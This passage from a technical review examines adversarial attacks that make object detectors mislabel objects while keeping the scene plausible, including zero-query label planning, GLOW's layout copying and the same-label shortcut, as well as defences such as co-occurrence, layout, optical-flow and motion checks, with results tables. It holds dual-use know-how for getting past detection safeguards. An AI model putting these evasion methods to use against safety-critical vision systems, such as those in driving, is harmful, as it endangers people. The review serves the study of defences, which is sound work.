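Such photographs are not rare in VOC. Cars make up 9% of the boat row in the printed matrix, behind only boats (54%) and people (27%), while birds make up 1%. *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022), a paper about teaching detectors new labels in stages, gives a separate count of VOC images, with an average of 0.2 cars in each image with a boat and 0.0, after rounding, in each image with a bird. A cut-off of 5 applied to the percentages in the boat row would keep cars and people and drop birds, whereas the invented table keeps birds and drops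 cars. The real check uses counts, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

### One attempt per image

The experiments used four detectors (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox) and 500 test images from each dataset, with two to six objects per image. Cai's group computed each perturbation on one detector and tried it on all four. An attempt succeeded if the detector gave the victim object its target label and the full list of detected labels passed the check.

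These are the success rates, in per cent, for perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN with a budget of 30. The figures for the other detectors are in the order RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox.

| Plan | VOC, Faster R-CNN | VOC, others | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 35.4 | 27.4 / 31.2 / 27.8 | 55.4 | 23.4 / 21.6 / 31.8 |
| Victim-only | 66.2 | 34.2 / 35.0 / 37.8 | 68.4 | 21.8 / 18.2 / 34.0 |
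| Consistent plan, random choice from T | 91.6 | 46.0 / 57.0 / 52.2 | 81.0 | 30.4 / 31.0 / 40.0 |
| Consistent plan, chosen with the success matrix | 93.0 | 49.2 / 57.2 / 54.0 | 82.8 | 29.8 / 32.6 / 46.0 |

The second row, "Few-Query 0" in the paper, is the opening round mentioned earlier. According to the pseudocode, it is a victim-only attack except for the rule about overlapping objects.

Results on VOC were very similar with Libra R-CNN as the surrogate. The success rates against Libra R-CNN itself were 34.8%, 63.2%, 88.6% and 92.8%, in the order of the table's rows.

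### Two thirds of victim-only attacks pass

In the white-box setting, the check stopped at most about a third of victim-only attempts, and probably fewer, since some attempts may have failed to fool the detector. The best consistent plan succeeded 93.0% of the time. If the victim-only attack changed the victim object's label at least that often, between 66% and 71% of the changed labels passed the check.

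Changing one object is usually enough to evade the co-occurrence check, which undercuts the paper's motivation. Cai and colleagues write in their introduction that changing one object is not enough to evade the context checks of Li's and Yin's groups. That may be true of those checks, but the experiments don't include them.

People are a large part of the explanation, at least on VOC. They make up 35% of the labelled objects in *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection*, and they appear with every other label. If every object other than the victim is a person, any target label passes the check. The check catches the boat at the junction because of the stop sign, but many photographs contain no object that rules out a label in this way.

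The paper's abstract compares the zero-query attack with random labels, which gives a gain of 58 percentage points on VOC (93.0% against 35.4%). Compared with the victim-only attack, the more natural alternative for an attacker who ignores context, the gain is 27 points on VOC and 14 on COCO.

### Why random labels do worse than no helpers

In the white-box setting, giving the other objects random labels does much worse than leaving them alone, probably because random labels can make any pair of objects inconsistent. A victim-only attack can do this only to pairs that include the victim object.

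The printed VOC matrix gives a rough idea of that risk. Of the 190 possible pairs of different labels, 88 have a value of at least 1% in at least one direction, and the rest round to zero in both. If the values rounded to zero were all exactly zero, two labels drawn at random would pass about 49% of the time, including draws that pick the same label twice, and each further object would lower the odds. A success rate of 35.4% for images with two to six objects is roughly what one would expect.

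On COCO, with its larger training set, random labels did better, at 55.4%. On the COCO black-box detectors, they were not clearly worse than the victim-only attack. Random labels won nine of 15 comparisons across the five budgets from 10 to 50, and both attacks averaged about 24%. One possible reason is that relabelling other objects makes the victim object easier to change on an unfamiliar detector, which roughly offsets the extra conflicts. Random helpers may have had the same effect in the earlier tests without a check. The published rates combine the two conditions for success, so they can't be used to confirm this explanation.

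### Did the gap in the algorithm matter?

The success rates suggest that conflicts between helpers were much less common than the pseudocode would allow. If two labels count as compatible when the printed matrix shows at least 1% in either direction, nine labels are compatible with boat: boat itself, aeroplane, bird, bus, car, chair, cow, dog and person. Two helpers drawn at random from those nine would conflict in 28 of 81 cases, or about a third, if every entry rounded to zero were exactly zero. Yet the version that draws helper labels at random succeeded on 91.6% of VOC images.

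Some of the zeros certainly stand for pairs that do occur. TV monitors show 0% in the bicycle row, but bicycles show 1% in the TV monitor row, so at least one photograph contains both. With a threshold of zero, such pairs pass. Images with only two objects have a single helper and can't have this conflict. A helper may also receive the target label itself, a shortcut that later work examined. The code may also have tested whole plans against the matrix, with the pseudocode leaving that step out. The published results don't show which of these matters most. With a higher threshold, fewer accidental pairs would pass, and an attacker who followed the algorithm as printed would probably fail more often.

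### How much the success matrix adds

Most of the improvement comes from choosing labels that fit the target, rather than from the success matrix, which Cai and colleagues call their key innovation. In the white-box VOC results, replacing the victim-only plan with a random choice from T adds 25.4 points, and using the matrix adds another 1.4.

The matrix raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 points across both datasets, all budgets and both surrogates (Libra R-CNN served as a surrogate only on VOC). With 500 images, a difference of that size in one comparison could easily be chance, but the rate rose in 56 of the 60 comparisons. The white-box gain was larger at the lowest budget, where fewer changes succeed and choosing easy ones matters more. With a budget of 10 on VOC, it was 5.4 points.

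The matrix helps on black-box detectors even though the attacker measures it on a different detector, which is somewhat surprising. Perhaps some changes, such as from one animal to a similar-looking one, are easy on any detector. The matrix also describes changes to individual objects, while a plan has to make all its changes within one perturbation budget, so its values are only a guide even in the white-box setting.

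### Failures on other detectors

Even the best plans succeeded only about half the time against the black-box detectors on VOC, and about a third of the time on COCO. The plan and the check were the same as in the white-box test, so the difference comes from perturbations that didn't have the intended effect on another detector. In one example, the attacker wanted RetinaNet to label a horse as a cat, but RetinaNet labeled it as a sheep. In another, the attacker wanted a dog to be labeled as a boat, but the detector no longer detected it.

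A partial failure can also expose the attack. If the car becomes a boat but the stop sign keeps its label, the detector outputs the same list as it would under a victim-only attack, and the check flags it. A plan that relies on a helper therefore succeeds only if at least two label changes work on a detector that the attacker has never tested.

Given enough attempts, an attacker who can see the detector's output does better than one who can't. On VOC with a budget of 30, one planned attempt with the success matrix beat five attempts with growing plans on Faster R-CNN (93.0% against 91.2%) but lost to six attempts (96.2%). On the other detectors, it was about level with three attempts. The figures in the paper's supplement don't support its claim that the same holds for COCO, where the planned attack beat three attempts in only one of 15 black-box comparisons and was about level with two attempts.

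The supplement also tests a defence that ignores context and aims to damage the perturbation by compressing each image as a JPEG before detection. At a quality setting of 95, this made almost no difference to the white-box result at a budget of 30 (92.8%). It mattered more at a budget of 10, where the rate fell from 70.6% to 55.8% on Faster R-CNN and from 23.2% to 15.6% on RetinaNet. A setting of 95 is very light, and the group didn't report results for stronger compression.

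### The attacker has the defender's table

"Zero-query" means only that the attacker gets no feedback. The attacker in these experiments still knows a great deal, including the exact co-occurrence matrix that the defender will use. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely realistic, since the two sides would normally have different photographs and perhaps different sets of labels. They suggest introducing controlled differences between the two matrices to see how quickly the success rate drops. The comparison of VOC and COCO in their transfer-attack paper suggested that the two are broadly similar. That is less reassuring for the attacker here, because a single pair present in one matrix and absent from the other can make the whole list fail.

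They also propose testing an attacker and a defender who use different kinds of context. For example, the attacker might plan with label counts while the defender uses a check like SCEME, which learns context from pixels. Such a check might flag a plan that satisfies a table of label pairs, because the planning algorithm ignores size, position and background.

The success matrix takes a lot of computation. VOC has 380 ordered pairs of different labels and COCO has 6,320, and the attacker has to repeat the measurements for each surrogate and budget. Estimating every COCO entry from 50 attacks would take 316,000 attacks for a single surrogate and budget, and each estimate could still have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Many attackers might decide that an average gain of 2.5 points doesn't justify this much computation.

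The paper does not report the defender's false alarm rate. It points out that all natural images in the dataset pass the check, but when the threshold is zero, this is true by definition for the images used to build the matrix. A new photograph can contain a pair that appears in none of those images, and the detector's own mistakes can also create one. Without knowing how often that happens, it is hard to tell whether catching at most a third of victim-only attacks justifies using the check.

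### Advice for defenders

The paper recommends that defenders keep updating their training data and label sets and develop more sophisticated models of context. But adding photographs without raising the threshold can only make the check more permissive, much as a larger training set would for SCENE-BERT. New data would help against an attacker with an old copy of the matrix only if the defender also raised the threshold or removed old photographs, so that some pairs the attacker relied on no longer passed.

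Adding labels looks more promising. A detector that could report a crosswalk, a kerb and a traffic light would give the check three more chances to reject a boat at the junction, and the attacker would have to relabel or hide each of them within the same perturbation budget. But the detector could also make more mistakes on unattacked images, and each one could set off a false alarm.

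## Adding position, size and number, 2024 onward

A co-occurrence check ignores boxes, so it accepts a "bird" with the size and position of a stop sign. Bao and colleagues designed GLOW ("global layout aware") to also get past checks on how the scene is arranged. It appeared as a preprint in February 2023 and at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024. The attacker finds a real photograph with labelled boxes in similar places and copies its labels.

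### How much did earlier attacks ignore layout?

Bao and colleagues correctly say in their introduction that earlier attacks either modelled only co-occurrence or considered sizes and distances relative to a given victim object. The helper attack that Cai and colleagues published in December 2021 is of the second kind, since it used relative locations and sizes as well as co-occurrence. Bao and colleagues later say, less precisely, that both kinds of attack largely neglect layout.

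The looser criticism is mostly right for objects already in the picture. The helper attack used its distance and size graphs to place phantom objects, but relabelled existing objects by co-occurrence alone. A phantom also only had to suit the victim object, so it could overlap something else or look wrong beside it. GLOW, however, does not add phantoms. If a scene lacks an object that would support the target label, the attacker has to relabel an existing box as one.

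Their other objection is that earlier attackers had to start with a particular victim object. An attacker might only want the detector to report an apple somewhere in the picture, and then choosing the victim object becomes part of the plan.

### Three kinds of request

GLOW handles three requests:

- In a given-object request, the attacker names the victim object and its target label, as in all the misclassification attacks so far.
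- In an any-object request, the attacker names only the target label.
- In a two-object request, the attacker wants exactly two objects with the target label and doesn't say which.

For given-object tests, Bao and colleagues used the largest box among detections with a confidence above 0.85. They expected large, confidently detected objects to be the hardest to change.

They chose target labels from those absent from the image, but not at random. They ranked the absent labels using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. A label's distance from the scene is its average distance from the labels already there:

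```
v(c) = [ d(c, s1) + d(c, s2) + ... + d(c, sN) ] / N
```

Here c is the candidate label, s1 to sN are the detected labels, and d is the cosine distance between two word vectors. The researchers then tested one label from near each end of the ranking and one from the middle. These appear in the tables below as "near", "middle" and "far".

### Choosing an object with a suitable box

When the request doesn't name a victim object, the attacker needs to know where objects with the target label usually appear and how large they are. GLOW estimates this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of measurements as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For each label, the attacker fits five clusters to the centre coordinates, height and width of that label's boxes in the COCO training set, all scaled to the image. One cluster for traffic lights might cover small boxes high in the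 picture, and another larger boxes around lights seen up close.

The model gives any box x a density w(x), which is high if many training boxes with that label resemble it:

```
w(x) = (1/Q) · [ π1·N1(x) + π2·N2(x) + ... + πQ·NQ(x) ]
```

Q is the number of clusters, and Nq and πq are the density and weight of cluster q. The attacker computes w for every detected box and relabels the one with the highest value, or the top two for a two-object request. Searching all possible boxes could have put a large object over empty background or on top of other objects.

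At the junction, an attacker who wants the detector to label something a boat would probably choose the car, since its low, wide box is more like a boat's than the stop sign's is. But w doesn't account for the background, so the boat would still be on a road.

### Copying the labels of a real photograph

The other objects now need labels. With 80 labels and three other objects, there are 512,000 possible combinations. GLOW avoids searching them by considering only arrangements that exist in the training set. The attacker gives two scores to every training photograph that contains the target label.

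The IoU score, s1, measures how well the photograph supports the victim object. It is the highest IoU between the victim object's box and any box in the photograph that has the target label. With two victim objects, s1 is the average of their scores.

The second score, s2, measures how badly the remaining boxes fit. The attacker computes it by pairing each remaining object with a different box in the photograph, using Hungarian matching, a standard method for finding the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch. Choosing the pair with the lowest mismatch first can give a worse total. Suppose the stop sign has a mismatch of 0.1 with box A and 0.2 with box B, while the person has a mismatch of 0.2 with A and 0.9 with B. Pairing the stop sign with A gives a total of 1.0, but pairing the person with A gives 0.4. The score s2 is the average mismatch per object, here 0.2.

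The combined score is:

```
s = s1 − λ · s2,   with λ = 0.5
```

If the car's box has an IoU of 0.6 with a boat in this photograph, the photograph scores 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Another photograph might have a better-placed boat, with an IoU of 0.7, but an average cost of 0.6 for the other boxes. It would score 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the attacker would use the first one. If box A belongs to a person and box B to a bird, the attacker keeps the person's label and changes the stop sign's label to bird, which puts the bird about where a real photograph had one.

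The chosen photograph must also match more than 95% of the objects in the attacked image, which means all of them if there are 20 or fewer. The attacker then uses TOG to compute a perturbation for the finished plan.

Copying from a single photograph also avoids a flaw in the zero-query planning algorithm, which could choose helpers that suited the target label but not each other. All the labels in a GLOW plan have appeared together in at least one photograph, so the plan passes a co-occurrence check with a threshold of zero, provided the defender counts the same photographs.

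### Where the formulas and the text disagree

The text describes finding the matching with the lowest cost, but the printed equation takes the highest. The cost adds the L1 distance, which is the total absolute difference between the four measurements of two boxes, to their generalised IoU, a version of IoU that still distinguishes near misses from distant ones when boxes don't overlap. A good match has a small L1 distance but a large generalised IoU, so neither the lowest nor the highest sum picks out the best matches. The researchers almost certainly meant to add a penalty for low generalised IoU, as DETR does in the matching step they cite. The example above assumes this.

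The formula for w divides by the number of clusters even though the weights of a mixture already add up to 1. This division affects how strict a fixed cut-off is, such as the 0.02 used in one of the tests below, but it doesn't change which box scores highest.

A more important gap concerns the number of objects. Bao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring how many objects of one kind are plausible. Yet their printed procedure computes s1 and s2 separately, so a single bed in the training photograph can support both the victim object and another object, or two victim objects. The formulas also let the attacker copy the target label to a third object when the request was for exactly two. The code may handle these cases.

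### The layout test

A co-occurrence check can't test whether any of this planning works, so Bao and colleagues added a layout test. It compares the detections on the perturbed image with every annotated photograph in the training set. A photograph matches a detected object if it has a box with the same label and an IoU above 0.5 with the detected box. The image passes if any one photograph matches more than half of the objects. Bao and colleagues don't specify whether that means half of the detected objects or half of those in the photograph. The first reading is more likely, because many photographs contain just one labelled person, so almost any street scene would pass under the second.

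This test is strict about position. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of only 0.5 when one is offset sideways by a third of its width. An image with four objects passes only if a single training photograph has three of the same labels in nearly the same places, and many genuine photographs must fail. The paper doesn't report how many do. Without that figure, a low pass rate for an attack can't show that the test would help a defender.

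The test is lenient in that the victim object doesn't have to be among the objects accounted for. If the junction has a car, a stop sign and a person, and the attacker changes only the car to a boat, an ordinary street photograph might account for the stop sign and the person. That is two of the three objects, which is enough for the boat to pass.

GLOW also has an advantage in this test, since the attacker copies labels from the same annotated photographs that the test uses.

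### Results for a given victim object

The experiments used 3,792 COCO images and 500 VOC images, with a perturbation budget of 30 and 50 rounds of TOG per image. In the white-box setting, the attacker computed the perturbation on Faster R-CNN for COCO images and on Faster R-CNN and YOLO together for VOC images. All the detectors were trained on COCO.

The first figure in each cell is the fooling rate, the percentage of attacks that succeed. An attack succeeds if the detector reports the target label in a box whose IoU with the victim object is above 0.3 and the detected labels pass the co-occurrence check. The second figure is the fooling rate when attacks must also pass the layout test.

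| Plan | COCO, far | COCO, middle | COCO, near | VOC, far | VOC, middle | VOC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim-only | 64 / 11 | 75 / 15 | 87 / 20 | 67 / 16 | 77 / 22 | 82 / 27 |
| Random labels | 45 / 6 | 54 / 8 | 58 / 7 | 48 / 8 | 61 / 14 | 66 / 14 |
| Target label for every object | 89 / 18 | 90 / 18 | 91 / 18 | 52 / 13 | 68 / 22 | 75 / 22 |
| Helpers chosen by co-occurrence | 86 / 9 | 87 / 9 | 90 / 7 | 46 / 8 | 63 / 9 | 74 / 11 |
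| GLOW | 85 / 20 | 87 / 22 | 89 / 21 | 61 / 20 | 76 / 28 | 79 / 29 |

GLOW has no clear advantage over the victim-only attack under the co-occurrence check alone. On COCO, it does much better when the target label is far from the scene, but only slightly better when the label is near. The victim-only attack does better in all three comparisons on VOC.

With the layout test added, GLOW does best in every column. For near labels on COCO, it succeeds 21% of the time, against 20% for a victim-only attack, which leaves the other objects alone. That difference could be chance. For far labels, the figures are 20% and 11%. Part of that gap comes from the fooling rate, but GLOW's attacks also passed the layout test more often among those that had already passed the co-occurrence check (24% against 17%).

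The paper's abstract gives an average relative improvement over earlier methods of about 30% for this request. The preprint by Bao and colleagues gave about 40%, with the same table of results. Adding the layout test improves on the best competing plan in each white-box column by an average of 16%.

Plans that choose helpers by co-occurrence do worse under the layout test than plans with no helpers. On COCO they succeed 7% to 9% of the time, against 11% to 20% for the victim-only plan. This supports the original criticism, because an attacker who relabels the stop sign without regard to its box removes a conflict between labels but creates one between the new label and the box. Lowering the perturbation budget to 10 raised the co-occurrence plans' success rate to between 13% and 14%, probably because more of the surrounding objects kept their real labels. The comparison leaves out the zero-query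 planner and its success matrix, even though Bao's group took their definition of the fooling rate from the same paper.

GLOW's best results are in the supplement, where the attacker computes the perturbation for VOC images on Faster R-CNN alone. With the layout test, GLOW succeeds 46%, 54% and 56% of the time for far, middle and near labels, compared with 32%, 39% and 48% for the victim-only attack. The co-occurrence check stops few attacks in the same experiment, as the victim-only attack gets past both the detector and the check on 93% to 96% of images.

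### One attempt on an unfamiliar detector

In the zero-query setting, every plan scored 4% or less on COCO once the layout test applied, and GLOW's best result on VOC was 18%, compared with 13% for the victim-only attack. The perturbation has to change several labels on a detector it wasn't computed for, and a mistake on the victim object or any of its helpers can make the layout inconsistent.

Every plan had one attempt here, so the fooling rates without the layout test help to separate the effect of helpers from that of extra attempts, which the 2021 tests couldn't do. With perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN, the victim-only attack succeeded against DETR on COCO images 8%, 16% and 23% of the time for far, middle and near labels. Random labels for the other objects raised this to 12%, 21% and 27%, even though they risked extra conflicts with the co-occurrence check. Relabelling the surroundings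 therefore probably makes the victim object easier to change on DETR. Random labels showed no such benefit on VOC, but GLOW did better than the victim-only attack in all three comparisons on DETR.

### Giving every object the same label

The crudest plan in the table has the highest white-box fooling rates on COCO. The attacker gives every object the target label, so the car, the stop sign and the person all become boats. The co-occurrence check only compares pairs of different labels, so this list passes, even though it would be strange to find three boats at a junction, one of them with the shape of a stop sign.

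An attacker using the shortcut needs no matrix or training photographs, and only has to know that the defence compares labels. On COCO, the shortcut beat GLOW and the co-occurrence helpers at all three distances. Bao and colleagues cite this as evidence that the check is vulnerable to "simple hacks" and that a better one is needed.

Their layout test only partly addresses the shortcut, which still scored 18% on COCO, close to GLOW's 20% to 22%. With a budget of 10 and a far target label, the shortcut scored 18% and GLOW 17%. Testing the number of objects is much more effective. For two-object requests on COCO, Bao's group counted an attack as successful if it changed the chosen objects, passed the co-occurrence check, put the target label in boxes with a w above 0.02 and produced exactly two objects with that label. The shortcut succeeded in only 14% to 17% of cases because it usually produced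 too many objects with the target label. GLOW succeeded in 48% to 53%, and relabelling only two randomly chosen objects succeeded in 35% to 50%.

This doesn't mean that counting would be enough for a defender, because the test relied on knowing that the attacker wanted exactly two objects. A real defender would have to judge whether the number of objects was plausible, and it's usually plausible for one picture to contain three boats.

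### When the attacker can choose the object

GLOW's advantage is larger when the attacker doesn't have to change a particular object. For any-object requests on COCO, an attack succeeded if the detector reported the target label anywhere in the image and the image passed the layout test. GLOW's success rate was 32% to 35%, compared with 17% to 25% for a victim-only attack on a randomly chosen object and 9% to 11% for co-occurrence helpers with a random victim.

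It is unclear how much of this comes from the copied labels. GLOW picks a victim object with a suitable box and then relabels the others, while the competing methods pick the victim at random and get neither benefit. Testing a victim-only attack on the object GLOW picks would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this test. If that attack did about as well as the full one, an attacker could avoid most layout conflicts by choosing the right victim, without relabeling other objects.

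For two-object requests, planning the whole scene adds little under the layout test. GLOW reaches 13% to 15% on COCO, compared with 10% to 14% for relabelling two random objects. On VOC, GLOW does better than random relabelling for far labels (7% versus 5%) but worse for middle labels (12% versus 16%) and near labels (11% versus 17%). Bao and colleagues point out that 38% of their VOC images have only two objects, so every method has the same plan for those images.

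### Far and near target labels

Every plan in the white-box table has a higher fooling rate for near labels than for far ones, and Bao and colleagues conclude that far labels are harder to attack. But the fooling rate combines two conditions, and a far label could fail either. The detector may not switch to it, or it may conflict with the other labels.

On COCO in the white-box setting, conflicts look like the main problem. The victim-only rate drops from 87% for near labels to 64% for far ones, while the rate for the same-label plan, which leaves no conflicts if it works, drops only from 91% to 89%. But in the zero-query setting, the same-label rate drops from 38% to 21%, which suggests far labels are also harder to produce on an unfamiliar detector.

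Word vectors are a rough measure of either difficulty. They reflect how people use words, and averaging them over every object in the scene doesn't isolate how closely the target label resembles the victim object. Bao's group say that word similarity wouldn't rule out pairs such as toilet and elephant. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) found that similarity measures from language models and vision-language models gave more useful target labels than WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, particularly for distant classes. It tested image classifiers, so it didn't measure conflicts between objects.

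Other evidence on the target label is mixed. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) found that mislabelling seemed easier when the detector already gave the attacker's chosen label a higher probability, but except on RetinaNet the effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for confidence in the targeted object's class. For backdoor attacks, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that segmentation models were easier to fool when the original and false classes were similar, although even relabelling cars as sky worked. *DETOUR* (2026), which tested backdoors in object detectors, found a difference of only about half a percentage point between the best and worst of three target labels. Resemblance between classes may matter less for backdoors because the model has learned to give the false label whenever a trigger appears.

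The background also affects how easily an attacker can add an object. In an illustration from *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), phantom cars were much easier to create than phantom boats on a racetrack, while boats were easier than cars on a beach. The two were equally easy on a plain black image. Boats were slightly easier than cars in a blue sky, which the paper attributes to the sky's resemblance to the sea. These are only four images, but they suggest that the detector itself may make a phantom boat harder to create on a road, whatever the labels around it.

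### What people found plausible

Bao and colleagues also asked three people to compare pairs of attacked results for the same image and say which was more realistic. The raters didn't know which method had produced which result, and they could answer "undecided", though the researchers discouraged it. All the comparisons used far target labels.

The paper's table of human judgements covers any-object requests on VOC, with one setting in its lower-left half and the other in its upper-right. The lower-left half is probably the white-box one. In the matching COCO tables, that half shows raters preferring the same-label plan to random labels 97% of the time, which would be surprising if most of the attacks had failed. These are the shares of comparisons in that half in which raters preferred GLOW, in per cent:

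| Request | Over victim-only | Over random labels | Over same label | Over co-occurrence helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, given object | 76 | 92 | 78 | 57 |
| VOC, any object | 78 | 89 | 80 | 70 |
| VOC, two objects | 76 | 86 | 68 | 69 |
| COCO, given object | 91 | 98 | 80 | 63 |
| COCO, any object | 91 | 98 | 83 | 76 |
| COCO, two objects | 93 | 99 | 81 | 78 |

This is the clearest evidence that people find a scene less plausible when an attack changes only the victim object. It is much stronger than the evidence from the layout test, where GLOW's lead over the victim-only attack was often small.

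In the other half, presumably the zero-query setting, raters preferred the victim-only result to GLOW's in 52% to 58% of the COCO comparisons. One likely reason is that the victim-only attack usually failed there. Its fooling rate for given-object requests with far labels was 8%, and an attack that changes nothing leaves the scene realistic. GLOW's failures may still have changed some surrounding labels. This explanation fits VOC less well, because raters there preferred the victim-only result in only 22% to 32% of the comparisons even though its fooling rate was also low.

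The human judgements and the automatic measures both rank GLOW first but rank the rest differently, although Bao and colleagues say that the judgements support the measures. In the white-box comparisons for given objects on COCO, raters preferred co-occurrence helpers to the victim-only plan 81% of the time and to the same-label plan 73% of the time, whereas the layout test ranks the helpers below both. People may care more about which objects appear together than about whether each box has a familiar size and position. If so, the layout test penalises plans that a human reviewer would accept.

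The raters also saw, beside each result, the COCO photograph with the most similar layout, which may have favoured the method that copies labels from COCO photographs. They chose the better of two attacked results rather than judging whether a single image looked wrong, so the percentages don't show how many of GLOW's scenes would fool a person checking for attacks.

### Attack planning after GLOW

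Later work uses scene context in other ways, and none of the attacks below assigns a planned label to every object in a detector's output. *MAGIC* (2024) uses language models to design a printable adversarial patch and choose its location so that the patch looks natural in the scene. The system does not use the detector's other labels to plan the attack.

Some planners target vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. *SceneTAP* (2024) plans misleading text for a scene and looks for a wrong answer that is believable there, such as "yellow" for a green traffic light. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) describes an attack that hides one object from such a model while preserving the rest of the scene. This victim-only plan makes sense for a hiding attack because removing an object rarely creates a conflict.

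Vision-language models may also be more likely to accept a false object if it fits the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tested them on objects that weren't in the picture, some chosen at random and others that often appear alongside the objects shown. The models rejected the random objects with high accuracy but made more mistakes on the plausible ones, which the paper attributes to learned co-occurrence. These errors occurred without any perturbation.

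Attacks on newer object detectors mostly aim to destroy the output. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that perturbations computed on YOLOv8x also disrupted Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector based on Swin Transformer. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), Yahn, Tekin and colleagues tested their attack on twelve large transformer detectors and reported that earlier methods were weak against this type. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) optimises directly against a transformer's attention, which cut the mean average precision of DINO-Swin-L from 56.8% to 1.44%. Newer detectors are therefore no safer from an attacker who only wants them to fail. These results don't measure whether an attacker can make a detector report a chosen label for every object, which is a harder task.

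Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO pose a further problem for attack planners and defenders, because the user types in the names of the objects to look for, so there is no fixed set of labels from which to build a co-occurrence matrix in advance. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) shows that attackers can plant backdoors in these detectors, but this requires tampering with the model. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) added computer-generated objects to street photographs and found that whether the detectors missed them depended strongly on where the objects were, more than on what they were. Position might therefore matter more than the choice of label when planning attacks on these detectors. Nobody seems to have tested this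 with planned labels, and the newest detector in GLOW's experiments, DETR, dates from 2020.

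## Checks that use more than one list of labels, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who copies the labels of a real photograph, as in GLOW, can make the detector's list look ordinary in almost every way a check on the list could test. But the list is still false, and other evidence about the same scene may contradict it. In a video of the junction, the "boat" moves like a car. Another vision model may label it a car in the same picture. To get past a check that uses such evidence, the attacker has to make the second source match the false label too.

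### Comparing a frame with earlier frames

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between two frames, to predict the current frame from an earlier one. It shifts the earlier frame's pixels to match this motion, producing a "pseudo frame", then runs the same vision model on the pseudo frame and the real one. A perturbation computed for the current frame is missing from the pseudo frame, so the two outputs should differ. If the attacker also perturbed the earlier frame, the shift may spoil that perturbation.

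For object detectors, the check compares the two outputs by how well their boxes overlap:

```
c = average, over every box b in the pseudo frame, of
    the highest IoU between b and any box in the current frame
```

This score doesn't depend on labels. If the detector reports a car in the pseudo frame and a boat in the same box in the current frame, the box scores a perfect 1. So AdvIT would miss an attack that changed only the label, which is what TOG's mislabelling attack is designed to do. Relabelling the stop sign as well wouldn't change the score, as long as its box stayed in place. A phantom object in the current frame wouldn't lower the score either, because the average covers only the boxes in the pseudo frame.

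The attack in the published tests evidently disturbed the boxes. Xiao and colleagues used DAG, which attacks every proposed region at once, and report a ROC-AUC between 0.97 and 1 for catching it in object detection. Stronger perturbations were harder to detect. With one earlier frame, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.983 to 0.835 when the perturbation budget rose from 2 to 32. With five earlier frames, it was still 0.95 at the higher budget.

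The group also tested an attacker who knew about the check and tried to fool the model on the current frame and the pseudo frames together. They report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. But in their formula the attacker perturbs only the current frame. The pseudo frame takes its pixels from an earlier frame, so the attacker can influence it only by distorting the motion estimate. Someone who could place the same pattern on an object in every frame would find this much easier. The paper on PercepGuard, a later video check, makes this point about adversarial patches, which can move along with the object.

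### Does the object move like its label?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, a check for self-driving cars. It uses an object's track, the sequence of boxes that the tracking software links as the same object. In a dashcam picture, a person's box is usually tall and thin and often near the edge, while the car ahead has a wider box that tends to stay near the centre.

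PercepGuard passes the track to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Trained on genuine tracks, the network predicts the label from the position, height and width of each box, without using any pixels. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It can make this decision from five frames.

Man's group tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, a driving-video dataset, with YOLOv3 as the detector and five labels: bike, bus, car, pedestrian and truck. PercepGuard raised a false alarm on 5% of genuine tracks. In the main experiment, the attacker used a patch to make the detector label a car as a person. The informed attacker knew PercepGuard's weights and also optimised the patch to make the boxes look like a person's. The images were 416 by 416 pixels.

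| Patch size in pixels | Uninformed attacks that fooled YOLOv3 | Share of those caught | Informed attacks that fooled YOLOv3 | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 83.5% | 99.6% | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 89.4% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.3% |
| 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

Even with the largest patch, only about 13% of informed attempts both fooled the detector and evaded PercepGuard. ADC was far more successful against SCEME. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but controlling the shape and movement of a box over several frames is probably harder than adjusting features inside a network. Man and colleagues also altered the boxes directly. In over 87% of 181 sequences, the LSTM's output changed only when the IoU between the altered and original boxes was 0.5 or less.

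The result depends heavily on how much of the picture the attacker can change. When an informed attacker could perturb everything except the sky, PercepGuard caught only 42% of the successful relabellings on BDD100K. By the paper's formula, about 51% of all attempts both changed the label and evaded PercepGuard, although its table lists 62.7%.

### Adding the car's own speed

A car that stays a steady distance ahead can produce bounding boxes much like those of a pedestrian in front of a stationary vehicle. The LSTM therefore also receives the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera and the relative speed of the object. These speeds help distinguish the two cases, because a person can't stay in front of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour.

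With these inputs, PercepGuard caught 99.4% of informed attacks that used the largest patch, and 96.9% of those that could perturb most of the scene. The abstract gives the 99.4% figure alongside the false alarm rate of 5%, but that rate comes from a different dataset. The speed experiments used videos from the driving simulator Carla, where the false alarm rate was 8%. The paper also does not report results for informed attacks on Carla without the speed inputs, so the improvement could be partly due to the change of dataset.

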